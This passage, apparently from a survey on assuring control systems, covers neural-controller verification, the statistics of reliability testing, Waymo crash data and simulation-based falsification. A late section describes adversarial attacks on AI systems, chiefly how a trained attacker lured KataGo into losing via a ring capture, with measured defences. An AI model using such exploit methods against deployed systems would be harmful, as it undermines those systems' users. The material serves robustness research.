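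The cart-and-pole controller updates its command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. CORA proved the required property only for a smaller starting set, with each side shortened to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

Nobody has yet solved the docking problem, in which the craft's speed limit falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of this limit. The starting set also leaves very little margin, since at one corner the craft already moves at 0.396 metres per second, against a limit of 0.403. JuliaReach can prove that the craft stays within the limit if the range of starting velocities is halved.

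How a controller was trained can affect verification time as much as its size does. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained the first on whole sets of states and the second on single points. CORA verified the first in 2.3 seconds and the second in 412 seconds.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

A Lyapunov function avoids accumulating errors, because its conditions concern only one step from each state and together imply stability for all time. Engineers can use a second neural network as this function, V, and train it along with the controller. The main condition is that V decreases at each step. Li and colleagues point out that the change in V over one step is a single function built from the plant's equations, the controller and V, so alpha-beta-CROWN can bound it much as it bounds a network. The same method applies to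 barrier functions, with the three barrier conditions replacing the Lyapunov ones.

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a typical training loop. The loop first trains V to resemble a quadratic bowl, then adjusts both networks wherever sampled states violate the conditions. With the networks frozen, a search program looks for the states with the worst violations and adds them to the training data for the next round. When the search finds no violations, a solver tries to prove the conditions by dividing the region into smaller and smaller boxes. Any box where the proof fails supplies new training points.

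Retraining the controller cannot remove every counterexample. For example, if the input u must stay between −1 and 1, no controller can bring the plant x′ = x + u back from x = 1.1, so the proof can only hold for a smaller region that excludes that state.

The solver also cannot reach a conclusion close to the target, because V and its rate of change both approach zero there and no enclosure lies strictly on one side of zero. Hu and colleagues exclude a small ball around the target from the solver's check and cover it with a classical Lyapunov argument for the linearised loop. That argument needs an upper limit on how sharply the equations curve. They take this limit from the largest value at densely sampled points, which tests the limit but does not prove it. Interval bounds could probably prove it, because the ball is small.

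Their examples have two or three states. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses an example with four, two for a pendulum and two for the controller's internal memory. The paper compares its method with an older one based on matrix inequalities, which replaces the sine in the pendulum's equation and the limit on its motor with simpler constraints that contain them. The certified regions below are areas in the plane of the pendulum's angle and speed.

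| | With a bounded disturbance | With a motor up to 25% too strong or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| After training only the certificate | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| After training both networks | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The final region in the first column is 78 times as large as the one from matrix inequalities, but most of this gain came from changing the verifier rather than from learning. With the same controller and certificate, a verifier that handles the sine and the motor limit directly made the region 51 times as large. Training then enlarged it by about another 50%. In the second column, the final region is ten times as large as the one from matrix inequalities. The matrix method took two seconds, while the full procedure took half an hour in one case and almost two hours in the other.

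The proven region could grow only slightly for this particular controller and certificate. In the first problem, a search for violations found none in a region of area 13.1, and the proof covers 12.5 of that. The pendulum cannot leave the proven region once inside, so the region also serves as a barrier.

A different kind of certificate can handle a system with ten state variables. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a quadrotor controller together with a measure of distance under which any two flights move closer together. Their bounds on the networks are part of the training objective, so the proof is complete when the objective reaches zero. Checking the bounds naively would involve more than 10³⁰ matrices, but a 1994 theorem reduces the number to 1,024. Training took under 11 minutes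 on a desktop computer, for a region 20 metres wide in each direction with tilts of up to 22.5 degrees.

The guarantee applies only while the flights stay well inside that region, and Harapanahalli and colleagues do not prove that they stay there. Some of their simulated flights left the region and came back. The method also does not enforce motor limits, which the pendulum proof includes.

### Plants known only from data

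All these proofs start from equations for the plant. If engineers have only measurements, they can fit a model and prove something about it, but they must also bound the difference between the model and the real plant.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, do this for lines of vehicles, where a small change of speed at the front should not grow as it passes down the line. They fit a neural network to each vehicle's behaviour and measure its error at every point of a grid. Between the points, they rely on limits on how fast the plant and the model can change. Suppose that the measured error is at most 0.01, the grid spacing is 0.02, and a unit change of input changes the output of either by at most 5 units. The error anywhere is then at most

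0.01 + ½(5 + 5) × 0.02 = 0.11

and the certificate needs a safety margin in proportion. Most of the 0.11 comes from places nobody measured. A program can compute the 5 for the fitted network, but the 5 for the real vehicle has to come from physical knowledge, and Zhou and colleagues assume that engineers have it. A finer grid reduces the error at a steep price, since 100 points for each of six inputs already means 10¹² measurements. On the other hand, each vehicle's condition involves only its neighbours, so a long line breaks up into many small proofs.

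Hu and colleagues instead assume that engineers know which terms can appear in the equations, such as the sine of an angle, but not their coefficients. Given a limit on the measurement noise, they prove stability for every set of coefficients that fits the data. For a pendulum, 50 noisy samples were enough. More data makes the proof harder because their limit on the total noise grows with the number of samples, but the method still worked with 1,000. The theorem covers noise in the data used for fitting but assumes that the controller later reads the state exactly.

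### Controllers that steer by camera

A camera adds another unknown, since a proof about distance must specify which images the controller will see. In 2021 Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford trained a generator network to produce runway images for an aircraft that taxis by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers that represent other variation in the image. Joining it to the controller makes one larger network with only a few inputs, which ordinary verification tools can handle. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the generator can produce. The proof does not cover snow or a parked truck if the generator cannot produce images of them. Katz and colleagues therefore also tested empirically how much of a set of plausible images the generator could reproduce.

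Lin and colleagues analyse the taxiing problem without modelling images. In their version, a network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from a wing camera, and a short formula turns the estimates into a steering command. They measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator, then showed that no sequence of errors within limits that include 99.68% of the measured errors could push the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline in 20 seconds. With limits that include 99.7%, their original controller is no longer safe, but others with different steering gains are.

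About one image in 300 therefore has an error that the theorem does not allow for. The proof is pessimistic in another way, because real errors seldom combine in the worst possible way for 20 seconds. A single bad estimate is unlikely to steer an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second off the runway. But bad estimates may come in runs, for instance along a stretch of worn markings, and an error rate that counts each image separately does not show this. The rate was also measured on images of a simulated runway, and a real one may look different.

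### How these proofs compare with the classical ones

The theorem can be as strong as a classical one when a certificate exists. Junnarkar and colleagues prove stability for a motor whose strength is off by up to 25%, even if the error changes from moment to moment. The small-gain theorem supports the same kind of claim. Their proof includes the motor's limit, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues had to leave such limits out of the F/A-18 analysis.

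A proof about a neural controller covers only one set of weights, so engineers have to redo it after any retraining, whereas the LQR guarantee and the braking theorem each cover a whole family of systems. LQG controllers also need a separate check for each design, but that check takes moments and gives an exact answer, while a neural verifier may run for an hour and return "unknown".

Size is the larger obstacle. None of the controllers in the 2026 comparison has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, although alpha-beta-CROWN can handle far larger networks on their own. A bound that is loose by a few per cent does little harm when a tool uses it once, but a closed-loop tool feeds it back 50 or 500 times, so the error can build up. Progress has also been slow. The 2026 comparison used the same problems as in 2025, and the four tools proved and refuted essentially the same ones,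 though JuliaReach was two to four times faster on several.

A controller's memory adds to the loop's state. The pendulum controller's memory adds two numbers. The language model that drove the Toyota had its earlier attempts in the same conversation, so that loop's state includes the whole transcript, which grows with every camera frame. None of the methods above can enclose a set of such transcripts and follow it from one command to the next.

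## What random testing and operating records can show

Anyone with a car and an empty parking lot can test the language-model driver by counting how often it leaves the course. Counting failures works equally well for a thermostat, a neural network and a language-model agent, and the strength of the claim it supports depends mostly on the number of runs.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that all of n runs succeed is

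(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

which drops to 5% when np reaches 3.0. So if p were above 3/n, a clean record of n runs would turn up less than one time in twenty. Statisticians express this by saying that p is below 3/n with 95% confidence. With one failure among the n runs, the relevant chance is that of at most one failure, (1 + np)e⁻ⁿᵖ, which drops to 5% when np reaches about 4.7.

| Independent runs | Upper bound on p, no failures | Upper bound on p, one failure |
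|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 63 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 630 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 630,000 |

The 95% means that the procedure produces a bound that is too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a particular system meets the bound, which also depends on what people knew about the system before the test. Strictly speaking, repairing the system after a failure restarts the count.

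### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation regulators want a failure that would destroy an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet flying 30 million hours a year would have about one such failure every 33 years. Showing that a system meets this limit by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

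In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered and rejected the ways around this. One is a "reliability growth model", which extrapolates the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cuts the rate to about a quarter. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second, and may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights, needs a rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The trend reaches that level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

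Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version is wrong on one input in a million and their errors are independent, two will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

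Testing cannot establish whether versions of more reliable programs fail independently, as Butler and Finelli illustrate. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would compute a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

An exception is a system that engineers can test much faster than it operates. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test time of 1.3 years for the same requirement. An emergency shutdown system might come close to that rate, but a flight controller does not, because it works continuously. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can justify a numerical estimate of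 software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### What prior evidence adds

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with Bayesian statistics, which start from a belief about the failure rate and update it as evidence arrives. Take a tester who begins with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

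t/(t + s)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only one half. To put the chance of failure in the next hour at one in a billion, a tester needs about a billion hours without a failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

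The obvious reply is that nobody starts with no opinion. The engineers may have used a careful process, or they may have a proof. In 2013 Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo studied how much such evidence can contribute if it is expressed as a probability θ that the software has no faults at all. If there is a fault, a high failure rate would probably have shown up during the test, and a very low one would do little harm. The worst case in between is a rate of about one failure per t hours. Working this through, the chance of failure in the next hour is at most about

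0.37 × (1 − θ)/(θt)

A thousand copies running continuously can collect a million hours without a failure in six weeks. If t is a million hours and θ is 90%, the bound is about 4 in 100 million. For the same t, lowering the bound to one in a billion requires a θ of about 99.7%.

So moderate testing can support an extreme claim if somebody can justify the 99.7%. A machine-checked proof is the most promising basis for it, but most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in unverified code around the verified parts, so a proof of one part is not enough to justify 99.7% for the whole system. The argument doesn't work for most learned agents. Everybody expects a camera-based driver or a language model to make some mistakes, so θ is close to zero and testing has to estimate how often the mistakes happen.

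Prior knowledge can also come from how physical structures behave. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30, so one test covers a range of loads. Tests of the classical cruise controller also cover a range of gaps, because its response changes smoothly and predictably with the gap. Results don't extend to nearby cases in this way for software with many branches, or for a language model that accepts or refuses a driving task depending on how it is phrased.

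### Counting deaths and injuries in driverless cars

Safety is easier to demonstrate for driving than for aviation because human drivers set a much lower standard. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same 3/n rule to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would have to be based on nearly a hundred deaths.

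Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now covered almost exactly the first distance. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
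|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row is based on about 180 Waymo crashes, so chance has little effect on it. The last row is based on only three, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even the 95% upper bound for three observed crashes, 7.75, is about a seventh of that number.

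#### The human baseline

Human crash rates are harder to measure than Waymo's. Waymo starts from police-reported crashes, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit these cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

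In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reviewed the federal crash reports for driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They considered 577 of the 736 crashes too minor to report. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

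The two estimates of the reduction in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, are close but rest on different figures. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark, but they also count fewer of Waymo's crashes. The combination least favourable to Waymo, its own count of 0.67 against their human rate of 1.49, gives a reduction of 55%, which is still large. The human benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 and theirs is 1.27, probably in part because theirs covers the whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to the busiest streets.

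Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is the right baseline for estimating what happens when driverless cars replace present traffic, but it doesn't show how the cars compare with an attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues add that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a system "safe". The age of the human-driven cars also affects the comparison, because new cars have better brakes and warning systems. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed this in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by using recent models as the baseline, and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars.

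In Teoh and colleagues' data, nearly half of the Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes were empty. This lowers the injury count, but it cannot explain the 82% fall in airbag deployments, because the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) objects that cities with Waymo cars have not become safer. It reports a 2.6% rise in San Francisco's traffic injuries between 2023 and 2025, although the figures it gives, 2,896 and 2,907, differ by only 0.4%. City totals also depend on enforcement, road design and traffic volume, and driverless cars do a small share of the driving. The objection is stronger against claims that robotaxis will soon transform road safety than against the crash rates per mile.

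#### Deaths

Waymo's miles include fatal crashes, so the figure of 275 million does not apply directly. At least two of these crashes fall within the period and cities of its analysis. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another driver then ran over him and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported a third death, in Dallas in August 2026, but the analysis ended before then and did not include Dallas.

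With two deaths instead of none, meeting Kalra and Paddock's standard takes about 580 million miles. Their national rate includes freeways and counts deaths, while the federal crash reports count the vehicles involved. A better baseline comes from Teoh and colleagues, who counted 4,895 involvements of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Chance alone would produce two or fewer with a probability of about 6%, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If one more fatal crash went uncounted, that probability rises to 15%.

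This calculation is rough because the human rate pools cities with different roads, but it is consistent with Waymo's statement that the company has too few miles to test fatalities separately. The absence of deaths in the institute's 50 million miles is even less informative, because human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash in that distance.

The published accounts do not blame the Waymo in either fatal crash. Leaving out both crashes would improve Waymo's record, but a fair comparison would then also have to leave out every human driver who was hit by someone else while waiting at a light, which is seldom possible with police data.

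The miles are therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes, and fewer serious ones, than the average human driver on the same kinds of streets. A lower death rate is likely but not yet established. The record is far too short to show that the cars meet the aviation standard. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 14 million hours, so even a record with no failures would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one per 4.5 million hours.

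### What the count assumes

All these calculations assume independent runs, unchanged software, conditions that represent real use, and a reliable way to recognise failure. Any of these assumptions can be wrong without the failure count showing it.

Suppose a car makes 3,000 trips on 30 days, and whether it fails depends mainly on that day's weather. The tester has then sampled only 30 days, so the bound on the failure rate is closer to 1 in 10 than to 1 in 1,000. Similarly, millions of miles on the same streets give a precise estimate for those streets but much less information about others.

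Pooled mileage is weaker evidence when the software changes, because it can hide a faulty update. Waymo combines all its releases, arguing that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each group and that recent miles dominate anyway. But if the fleet had driven 250 million miles at today's injury rate and a faulty update then tripled that rate for 20 million miles, the pooled reduction would slip only from 82% to 80%. Analyzing the new release separately would reveal the problem, with about 40 injury crashes instead of the expected 13. Deaths are too rare for the same check, since even 20 million miles without one would only put an upper bound of 15 per 100 million miles on the rate, about seven times the human figure.

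Outsiders cannot easily compare one software release with another. The federal report on the Tempe crash lists the software as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10", according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), but Waymo's mileage downloads sort the miles by place, not by release.

A better defence of pooling is to treat the company's release process, rather than any one program, as the thing being tested. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies of these cars found crash rates 64% and 55% below the human rate, close to their own 68%, although the technology changed and the service area grew. That is reasonable evidence that the next ordinary update will be acceptable, but weaker evidence for a major redesign, such as replacing the sensors and the driving model together.

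Waymo's miles also cover a narrower range of conditions than human driving. Its analysis leaves out freeways, and its cities have hardly any snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The pooled result may not hold in every city. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. At that rate, there would be none about 15% of the time by chance. The result also does not carry over to other companies. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate, and a company with a poor record has little reason to publish its own.

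Finally, someone has to recognise the failures. If the judge notices only a fraction q of them, a clean record bounds the failure rate at 3/(qn), so missing half the failures doubles the bound. Crashes are easier to recognise than near misses or wrong answers that nobody checks, because crashes leave evidence such as deployed airbags and police reports.

### Making rare failures common

Simulated miles cost less than real ones, and testers can create rare events on purpose. In importance sampling, the tester draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then adjusts the failure count to correct for the oversampling.

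Suppose a cruise controller fails only when the car ahead brakes very hard and the road is wet. Hard braking happens on one trip in 10,000 and wet roads on one in 100, independently, so both occur on one trip in a million. If the controller fails on 40% of those trips, it fails on 4 trips in 10 million overall. A thousand ordinary simulated trips would almost certainly show no failure.

Now the tester makes each condition occur on half the trips. About 250 of 1,000 trips then have both, and about 100 fail. Each failure receives a weight, the real probability of its conditions divided by the probability in the simulation:

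0.000001/0.25 = 0.000004

The estimate is 100 × 0.000004/1,000, or 4 in 10 million, which is correct. Its standard error is a little under 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 280 million trips for the same precision.

The method depends on knowing roughly which conditions cause failures. If the controller also had a fault that caused a failure on one in 100,000 trips in dry weather with gentle traffic, the true failure rate would be about 26 times the estimate. But only about 250 of the simulated trips have those conditions, so the chance of the fault appearing in the simulation is 0.25%. The calculated standard error would stay just under 10% and would not reveal the missed fault.

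Another approach, called splitting, needs less knowledge of the causes. The tester simulates ordinary trips, keeps the 10% of trips in which the gap became smallest, starts many new trips from those moments, and again keeps the worst 10%. If six rounds lead to a crash, its probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the whole procedure takes a few thousand runs. Splitting works well when danger builds gradually. It works less well for sudden failures, such as a camera missing a pedestrian entirely, because there is no shrinking gap to follow.

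In a 2023 *Nature* study, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to do the sampling. They began with a model of everyday traffic built from recorded human driving. Other vehicles in this traffic mostly behave normally, but at selected moments a trained agent makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The sampling weights then correct for the extra danger.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards, worked poorly on this task because at most moments nothing the other vehicles do affects the chance of a crash. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while it reacted to simulated traffic. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary sampling.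 A 100,000-fold speedup would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 2,750.

Those miles would not be equivalent to road miles, though. The weights remove the bias that the dangerous manoeuvres introduce, so the answer is correct for the traffic model. But no number of runs can show whether the traffic model is correct for a real city.

### Errors in the simulator

In the cruise-control example, suppose roads are actually wet on three trips in 100 instead of one. The true failure rate is then three times the estimate. A million more runs would shrink the 10% standard error to almost nothing but would not reduce the threefold error.

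Errors in the simulator's physics have the same effect. If the simulated brakes deliver 4 m/s² on a wet road and the real ones 3, a car at 20 m/s stops in 50 metres in the simulator and 67 on the road. The simulator will miss every crash with an obstacle between those distances.

Estimates of rare failures are especially sensitive to errors in the simulator. Suppose a controller fails when a normally distributed disturbance exceeds a fixed limit, and the simulator understates the disturbance's standard deviation by 10%. If the limit lies at one standard deviation in the simulator, the real failure rate is 16% higher than the estimate. If it lies at five standard deviations, the real rate is about 12 times higher. The rarer the failure, the more accurately the engineer has to know the extremes of the distribution, and data about extremes are scarce.

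Comparing simulated runs with real ones helps mostly with ordinary driving, since engineers can hardly stage fatal crashes. The nearest substitute is to reconstruct past crashes. In a study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These figures suggest why the death rate for driverless cars on real roads may turn out to be low. However, the reconstructions cover only crashes that human drivers had, and a driverless car may have crashes that a human driver would have avoided.

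## Deliberate searches for failure and adversarial inputs

Importance sampling makes failures common enough to count. A tester who only wants to know whether the system can fail can instead use the result of each simulated run to choose a more dangerous run next. Corso and colleagues use the term falsification for this search for disturbances that make a system fail.

### Scoring a near miss

The search needs a score that falls as a run gets closer to failure. For two aircraft, the score can be the smallest distance between them. If engineers write the specification in temporal logic, a notation for requirements about events over time, they can derive the score from it. For example, the cruise-control rule from *OVERT* requires the gap to always be at least the minimum for the current speed. The score at each moment is the actual gap minus the required one. Because the rule must always hold,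 the score of the whole run is the lowest of these. If the scores over a run are 15 metres, 8, 3 and 6, the run scores 3. A run with a negative score breaks the rule.

A good score can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to find a failure. Suppose the lead car either brakes or accelerates in each of 20 seconds, and only one of the million or so possible sequences causes a crash. Random trials would need about a million runs on average to find it. But if each correct choice brings the cars closer, whatever the other choices are, the tester can find the crash in 21 runs by changing one second at a time and keeping the changes that lower the score. If the score stays the same until all 20 choices are right, the tester again needs about a million runs on average.

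Stanford AI Lab's overview of these methods lists many ways to run the search, including genetic algorithms and trees that grow towards unexplored states. One such tree found failures of an adaptive cruise controller in which the lead car moved in complicated ways that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. Falsification needs only a simulator and a score, so it works on classical controllers like this one as well as on neural networks with a billion weights.

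### The most likely failure

Falsification can easily turn up failures that nobody can do anything about. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment. Their method looks for the most likely failure instead. A learning program chooses the disturbances and receives a reward with three parts:

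- At every step, it gets the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it gets a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses points in proportion to the miss distance.

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most probable failing run earns the highest reward. For example, three moderate gusts with a probability of 0.1 each reduce the reward by 6.9 points, while a single gust with a probability of 0.0001 reduces it by 9.2. If either would cause the failure, the three moderate gusts earn the higher reward.

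Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system whose advice Jeannin and colleagues had compared with proved safe sets. They had only a compiled program whose internal state they could not read, so they let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determined how the pilots flew when they had no advice to follow. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the search could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

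They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, running up to 2,000 simulated flights for each. The starting positions came from a statistical model of US radar data and were likely to lead to a near collision. Near collisions were defined by the same distances as in Jeannin and colleagues' proof. The search found near collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a separate comparison, random sampling with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

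Many of the failures depended on the pilot's reaction time, which the simulation set at five seconds for the first advice. In one, ACAS X told the higher aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. Other failures required a pilot to manoeuvre sharply against the advice before obeying it, which Lee and colleagues considered extremely rare in practice.

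The most useful finding involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that determine which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In the failures, all three received conflicting messages, so they all held the same vertical rate and flew towards each other. The developers already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this and were working on the problem in both ACAS X and TCAS, the older system that ACAS X replaces.

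Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 encounters in which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 in which only TCAS did. These counts come from a search for unusual cases, so they are not failure rates. Better evidence that ACAS X is safer comes from large ordinary simulations, in which it reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

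The search covered situations that the proof left out. The aircraft in Jeannin and colleagues' proof fly straight, while several of the near collisions happened because aircraft turned towards each other. However, the search found no near collisions in 82 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues write that either none were possible from those starting positions or the search missed them.

### Why average accuracy says little about worst cases

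In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make image classifiers give wrong answers by changing photographs too slightly for people to notice. An adversarial input is one that an opponent or a search program chooses in order to cause a failure.

A classifier can be accurate and still have this weakness, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose it computes a score by multiplying each of an image's 150,528 colour values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Random noise that moves every value up or down by 1/255 changes the score by about 0.015, because most of the changes cancel. An opponent who knows the signs of the weights can move every value by the same amount in the harmful direction, which changes the score by 5.9, or 388 times as much. Random testing is extremely unlikely to produce a change close to that size. Real networks are not this simple,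 but for small changes many behave approximately like such a sum.

Test accuracy measures how often the classifier is right on images from some distribution. An opponent chooses inputs deliberately, so even those that are very rare in that distribution can matter.

Attackers cannot always edit an agent's inputs directly. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained agents to move in ways that made opposing simulated humanoid robots fail, a type of strategy called an adversarial policy. The defeated robots were worse at their games than people would be, which left open whether a much stronger agent would have the same weakness.

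### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is a good test case because the best programs are far stronger than any person and train against an opponent from the start. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones that they surround completely. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to explore possible continuations, and it plays better with more search steps, called visits.

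Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it could not see the network's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

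The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

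Repeating the training against the patched version of KataGo produced a different attack. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Training this attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

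The attacker is a bad Go player and loses to amateurs. A co-author who plays Go at expert level studied the attacker's games, learned the ring attack and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, a result few people in Go had expected, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but other people had already beaten it with the ring attack.

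KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. An operating record can therefore be a very poor guide to how a system will perform once someone starts looking for failures. The earlier opponents were trying to play good Go, so their games hardly tested how KataGo plays against someone who isn't.

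### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, starts a small share of training games from positions with rings. The second alternates for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaces KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

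| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More positions in training (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
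| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

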